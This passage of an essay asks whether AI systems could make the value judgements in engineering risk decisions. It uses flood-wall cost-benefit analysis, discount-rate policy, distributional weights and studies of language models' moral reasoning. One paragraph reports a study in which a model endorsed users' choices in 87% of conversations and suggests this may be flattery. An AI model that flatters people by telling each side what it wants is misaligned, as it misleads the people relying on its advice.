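| 3.1% | US guidance for federal programmes, 2023 to 2025, for benefits not adjusted for risk | £29.0 million | +£14.0 million |
| 3.25% | US planning of water projects, fiscal year 2026 | £27.7 million | +£12.7 million |
| 5.5% | Dutch flood standards | £16.4 million | +£1.4 million |
| 7% | US guidance for federal programmes since April 2025 | £12.9 million | −£2.1 million |

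The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many American flood defences, has had to use two discount rates for the same project. The Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects* (2016) explains that the Corps planned projects at a low rate set by law, but the executive branch used 7% to choose which ones to fund, and largely excluded those whose benefits were less than 2.5 times their costs at that rate. The higher wall's benefits are 1.8 times its cost at 3.25% and 0.9 times at 7%, so it could have been approved and then waited indefinitely for funding.

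Supporters of the 7% rate argue that money spent on a wall could have earned that much in private investment, while supporters of a low rate argue that public works last for generations and that a high rate gives almost no weight to the people who will live behind them later. Part of this dispute is factual. Economists have also criticised the Corps for applying a rate that includes inflation to benefits that exclude it, a mistake that a machine could correct. But measuring rivers or markets cannot settle how much today's taxpayers owe to the town's residents in 2090.

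The general US rate has changed with the government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set it at 3.1% in November 2023 (*Circular A-94 Appendix D*, 2023). In April 2025, OMB's new director revoked that guidance and brought back the 1992 version, which has a 7% rate (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025). For the higher wall, this change would more than halve the value of the savings, even though the flood risk was the same.

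Choosing the rate is part of what the economists call payoff judgement, and better prediction sometimes makes that choice unnecessary. The choice between 3% and 7% affects the decision only if the higher wall saves between £0.45 million and £1.05 million a year. If a better flood model showed that a flood would do £80 million of damage, the wall would save £1.2 million a year and be worth building at either rate.

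### Who bears the losses

Now suppose two districts each need a £15 million wall, and either wall would reduce the chance of a flood by the same amount as before. The town uses a 5% rate.

| | Expensive district | Cheaper district |
|---|---|---|
| Houses that would flood | 300 | 900 |
| Damage to each | £200,000 | £50,000 |
| Expected yearly saving | £0.9 million | £0.675 million |
| Value of the saving at 5% | £18 million | £13.5 million |

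The calculation justifies a wall in the expensive district but not one that would protect three times as many households. A committee member made a similar complaint about the Corps at a U.S. Senate hearing, saying that the communities most in need of federal investment are often the last to receive it.

A government can correct for this by giving more weight to poorer people's losses. If each pound lost in the cheaper district counted as £1.50, its wall would be worth about £20 million. The US Office of Management and Budget introduced such weights in its guidance on regulations in 2023. The economist Viscusi, in *Circular A-4 peer review comments and guidance for future revisions*, called them the guidance's most problematic component, arguing that an analysis that uses them no longer tests efficiency. The Office rescinded the guidance in February 2025, according to *Comparing the draft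 and final Circular A-4*. Leaving the weights out is also a choice about values, since it counts a pound lost by a poor household the same as a pound lost by a rich one.

Expected losses also leave out who agreed to the risk. Sven Ove Hansson argues in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that two risks of the same size may not be equally acceptable, because it matters whether people endanger themselves or others to get rich. If the town's wall pushed floodwater onto a farm across the river, the farmer could reasonably object even if the total damage fell.

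Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on how many people are exposed to it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the example of a car with a technical fault that causes 0.01 deaths a year when 1,000 people own one. If 10 million people buy the car, the fault causes 100 deaths a year, although each owner's risk is the same as before. A design rule that one AI system applied across a whole country could similarly cause many deaths even if the risk to each person were small.

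### Whether facts and values separate

The flood-wall example keeps the discount rate separate from the hydraulics, but working engineers often mix value judgements like this with technical estimates. In the earlier drainage example, £30,000 of drainage is worth installing if the chance of hidden water exceeds 1.5%. Suppose an engineer's best estimate is 1%, but the evidence is thin and the chance could be as high as 3%. Her client will probably leave the drainage out if she reports 1% and install it if she cautiously reports 3%, so her choice of number nearly makes the decision for him. Safety factors have the same effect, and *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* concludes that their use often makes it difficult to separate assessing a risk from managing it.

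Definitions can also contain values. Under ENW's working rule, a neighbourhood has not flooded if the water averages less than 20 centimetres deep, so people can have 15 centimetres of water in their kitchens without their neighbourhood counting as flooded. Even Schneier's tumour example involves a value choice. Whether the tumour is cancerous is a fact, but how suspicious a scan must look before software flags it depends on how people weigh missed cancers against false alarms.

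AI could make it easier to separate facts from values. A consultant might charge for every new version of a cost-benefit analysis, while an AI system could show a council the best wall height at ten discount rates, with and without extra weight for poorer districts, in a few minutes. Somebody would still have to notice which inputs were value choices and ask for the alternatives, so a clean division is unrealistic. But people could make many more of these choices knowingly than they do now.

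### Whether AI can work out what people value

An AI system doesn't need values of its own to choose a wall for a town if it can infer what the residents value. It would have to identify everything that matters to them and weigh those things as they would.

Current AI systems are good at noticing what is relevant to a moral dilemma. Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked language models to list what a good analysis of each of 100 moral dilemmas should consider in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*. Three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what human experts had listed, and models also raised many relevant points that the experts had left out. This counts against Rustell's claim that AI can deal only with what can be quantified. However, a very small model covered 81%, so high scores may reflect long lists more than insight.

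Models look less reliable at weighing one value against another. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as an act of cruelty or a betrayal. Anyone who thinks cruelty is worse than betrayal, and betrayal worse than unfairness, should also think cruelty is worse than unfairness. The models' choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets of questions. Swapping the order of the two options changed the pattern of choices in 26 of 30 comparisons, including three of the six for GPT-5.2, the steadiest model. Averaging each model's answers hid these inconsistencies and made four of the five appear to have a tidy ranking.

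Wasson and colleagues made the models answer without reasoning first, and newer models have since appeared, so current systems may do better. The same caution applies to *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which also tested older models. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, those models preferred inaction more strongly than people do, and their answers depended on whether a question was worded for a "yes" or a "no". A system with a bias towards inaction might favour the lower wall because it involves doing less.

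A model's own choice can also be a poor guide to what people would choose. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. People who received no advice gave the charity about £30 on average. When the researchers put the decision to ChatGPT-5.5 directly, it gave the charity the full £97 all 20 times. But when it advised people in conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £37, almost the same as human advisers suggested.

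The model seems to have adapted to the person it was advising, which could be a sign that it can learn people's values, or could be flattery. It endorsed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. If a council leader wanted the lower wall and a resident wanted the higher one, such an adviser might give each of them equally good arguments for their own choice. The experiment didn't ask the model to predict what people would give, so it doesn't directly test whether the model can infer their values.

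*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) discusses a study in which GPT-3.5's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with those of human participants. A high correlation does not show that a model's numbers are close to people's. If residents would pay £100, £200 and £300 a year for three levels of flood protection, and a model predicts £200, £400 and £600, the correlation is perfect. But every prediction is twice the true value, so a town that relied on them would build too high a wall.

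Even perfect knowledge of what each resident wants might not determine the choice. One reader replied to Schneier that once society decides how to combine its values, there is probably a best answer, which AI could help to find. But people disagree about how to combine them, and the method can decide the result. Suppose three equal groups of residents rank three ways to spend the money:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
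|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Higher wall | Buying out flood-prone homes | New school |
| Group B | Buying out flood-prone homes | New school | Higher wall |
| Group C | New school | Higher wall | Buying out flood-prone homes |

Two-thirds of residents prefer the wall to the buyouts, two-thirds prefer the buyouts to the school, and two-thirds prefer the school to the wall. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. No amount of data about the residents removes it, so somebody has to choose a rule for the town to decide by.

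### What people do with AI's moral advice

If people keep the final decision but take an AI adviser's word for what is right, they control the values only in name. ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026) describes research in which 72% of people said, without seeing any advice, that they would not prefer an AI response to an ethical question. The figure was 53% among people who read both human and AI advice and knew which was which, and 46% among those who didn't know. Disliking AI advice in principle may therefore do little to stop people from relying on it once they see it.

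*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested whether people were persuaded by the reasons or by the adviser. Participants received advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to put themselves or others first. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. It also made no difference whether the AI system's earlier advice had been sensible or irrelevant. Participants seem to have accepted each answer if it looked good enough.

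Changing a stated opinion is easier than changing what someone does with money. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, people rated the AI adviser as more trustworthy and convincing than the human one, but neither adviser significantly changed how much people gave. Those advised by AI gave about £5 less on average than those without advice, a difference that could be due to chance. A councillor's vote on a flood wall falls between the two, since it has real consequences but the councillor is spending other people's money.

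### Choosing well and having the right to choose

A doctor may know better than her patient which treatment will make him happiest, but he can still refuse it. Choosing well is different from having the standing to choose, which means being entitled to make the decision. This distinction gives people a reason to keep value choices even if AI becomes better at them. Applied to the flood wall, the argument is:

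1. Nobody may impose a serious risk on other people without their consent, or without authority from a procedure that they can reasonably be expected to accept.
2. The residents can't each consent to a different level of protection, because they share one wall.
3. So the choice of height needs an authorised procedure, such as a vote by an elected council.
4. Choosing well does not give an AI system that authority.

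People care about how a decision is made as well as its result. Kristin Shrader-Frechette's *Risk and Rationality* describes New Jersey residents who took officials hostage after being shut out of decisions about a hazardous waste site. Such protests show how strongly people can object to being excluded, but they don't show that the protesters were right about the risk.

The argument has a gap, because an elected body can authorise a machine to decide. US law already sets the discount rate for planning water projects by formula. The rate follows the average yield on long-term government bonds but can't move by more than a quarter of a percentage point a year. Although the yield was 4.73%, the rate rose only from 3% to 3.25% for fiscal year 2026, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026). Officials calculate the rate without having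 to judge whether it is fair, and Congress can change the formula. A council could similarly let an AI system set the heights of its walls within limits and keep the power to overrule it. That power would give the council little control if councillors accepted whatever looked good enough, as Landes and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

The argument also gives less support to the engineer than Rustell's version suggests. Nobody elected her to decide how much risk the public should run, and she doesn't gain that authority by being licensed as competent or legally accountable for a wall. If she thinks the discount rate should be 3% and the council has chosen 7%, she can argue for the higher wall, but she has no more right than an AI system to impose it. The committees that write design codes face a similar objection. *Current Safety Acceptance Criteria in Codes and Standards* describes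 the aim of structural codes as delivering risks acceptable to the public, but specialists generally choose the numbers. Their authority has to come from the public bodies that adopt the codes.

An engineer has more discretion on private work, because a client can consent to risks that fall only on him. He may accept a garden wall that will probably crack, but he can't accept a collapse on behalf of the neighbour below. The engineer still has to find out which risks the client is running, explain them and refuse to design below the legal minimum. Those duties depend mostly on her knowledge of walls and ground, so whether AI could take them over is again a question of ability.

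Elected councils don't answer to everyone their decisions put at risk, because people downstream and people not yet born can't vote for them. The Dutch limit on individual risk partly addresses this by protecting everyone behind the main flood defences, however little their property is worth. The limit also needs few human decisions, since Parliament approved standards for 234 stretches of flood defence in a single law that requires a review every twelve years.
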